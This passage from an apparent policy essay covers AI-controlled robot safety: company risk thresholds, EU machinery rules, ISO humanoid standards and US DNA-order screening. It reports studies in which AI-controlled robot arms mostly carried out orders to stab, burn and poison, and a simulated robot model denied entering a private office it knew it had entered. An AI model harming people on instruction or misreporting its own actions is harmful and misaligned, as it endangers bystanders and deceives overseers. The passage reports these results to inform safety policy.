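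The share of robot production done by robots is the measurement most closely tied to the fear of AI systems that could survive without people, but it will probably be the last to reach its warning threshold. By the time robots do most of the work of making robots, including the parts, the number of robots may be growing too fast for a safeguard that takes four years to put in place. Planners could get earlier warning by tracking the share separately for assembly, gears, motors and repairs.

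### Thresholds at AI companies

Neither Google nor OpenAI has a threshold for physical ability. Google's critical levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, "harmful manipulation" (changing people's beliefs, not handling objects) and AI research. Google also has a lower level for models that might be able to undermine human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other areas the company is studying, such as long-range autonomy and self-replication, but robots are not among them.

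This gap is smaller than it sounds, because today's most plausible routes to large-scale physical harm involve hacking and biology, which both companies cover. The AI research thresholds might also give early warning if advanced AI is going to speed up robotics. But a company could develop a model that runs a robot factory without crossing any threshold meant for that ability.

Google DeepMind's safety tests for its robot models focus mostly on accidents. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to stacked slices of cheese with holes in different places, which together stop a hazard from becoming an accident. For a model that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) tracked collision rates and quality of motion, mainly on stationary two-armed machines. The terms for its July 2026 reasoning model prohibit safety-critical uses, including in healthcare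 and transport (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). This protects patients from a careless hospital, but a malicious user can ignore the terms.

### Rules for machines and humanoids

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and covers software, autonomous systems and AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a machine with an AI safety component would also have faced separate rules for high-risk AI. Lawmakers changed this in July 2026, before those rules applied to machinery. The European Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). If it takes until then, the new regulation will operate for about 18 months without them. Its general safety requirements will still apply, and manufacturers will have to assess risks against what Taylor Wessing (2026) calls the relevant state of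 science and technology.

You can usually make an ordinary factory arm safe by cutting its power, but a walking humanoid without power falls over. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for self-balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. When it proposed the standard, ISO noted that its rules for driverless trucks exclude these robots and that its rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around.

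Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would mean publication in mid-2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working outside safety fences within 18 months of October 2026, or by about April 2028. Agility plans to give customers access to its Digit 5 robot in 2027. Even with a clear need and cooperative manufacturers, the standard may therefore be published after humanoids have started working outside fences.

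The draft also covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO is separately updating its 2014 standard for robots that serve people, and the new version, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached the final-draft stage. China has moved faster, and Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes it as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard specifically for humanoids.

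### Accidents, misuse and harmful controllers

Workplace safety rules were developed to protect people from machines that fail or that workers use carelessly. The draft humanoid standard covers intended use and misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a worker stepping into the robot's path. Engineers estimate how likely each failure is and add protection until the risk is acceptable. If two independent sensors each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters, both will miss the same person about once in a million.

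That calculation fails when somebody intends harm. A hostile user, or an AI controller with a harmful goal, could act when protection is weakest, so failures would not be random or independent. A robot could also hurt people while following every rule about speed and collisions, for example by carefully preparing something poisonous.

In a September 2026 test called RoboHarm, three AI models controlled two-armed robots and were told to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. A robot that carries out such an instruction smoothly would still do well on collision tests.

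A controller can be dangerous without any harmful goal. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they described in text what they would do, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not real-world rates. But the results are good evidence that companies can't establish a robot's safety by testing its model only in text.

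Some rules meant to prevent accidents also help against deliberate harm. A motor too weak to injure anyone and a stop button that the robot's software can't override both protect people no matter who controls the robot. The Machinery Regulation also requires protection against unauthorised access and tampering, according to ESA Automation's *New EU Machinery Regulation*. That addresses outside hackers, but not an owner who gives a harmful order or an AI system that already has permission to control the machine. Force limits won't work for every robot either, because one that lifts patients has to be strong enough to injure them.

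### Checking DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check who is ordering and whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen. This is a *physical checkpoint*, a step that a plan requires and that people can inspect. It works the same way whether a scientist, a novice with a chatbot or a robot will do the laboratory work. It may become more important if robots make laboratory skill easier to obtain.

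The United States will have taken almost 18 years to build this checkpoint. HHS published draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), in November 2009. The government issued a policy with verification and penalties on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The policy also requires benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

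The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it leaves out many of the people a planner would worry about. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which two senators introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has a similar bill. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt American rules to keep access to the US market, which would extend the rules abroad without a treaty.

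Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, some suppliers would not screen, so other safeguards are needed besides DNA screening. Border inspection is one. Atanda (2026) points out in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that US agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

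### The case against acting early

For decades, people have expected household robots too soon. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have one by 2020. If a government had believed the analyst and run a $100 million-a-year safeguard from 1993, it would have spent $3.3 billion by now on a danger that hasn't arrived.

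Rules written now for humanoids could also miss wheeled robots with suction cups, which may do much of the work first. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing robot safety frameworks assume predictable machines in controlled places. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* defends the EU's delay, arguing that rules for fast-changing systems cannot be enforced until technical standards mature.

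Officials' time is also limited. An official who spends 2027 designing licences for robots that don't exist can't spend that year closing the gap in DNA screening or protecting water plants from AI hackers. Those dangers are nearer, and the safeguards against them would be useful whichever robot forecast turns out to be right.

These objections are strong against expensive rules specifically for capable robots, but weak against running independent tests, counting robots properly or drafting rules that nobody has to follow yet. Cheap preparation also matters because the four-year lead time in the invented example may be optimistic. If licensing took as long as DNA screening, even a planner working from the 2040 median should have started in 2022. Much of that 18-year wait came from a lack of political will rather than technical difficulty. A government that took the danger seriously could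 move faster, but a planner can't assume the government will do so.
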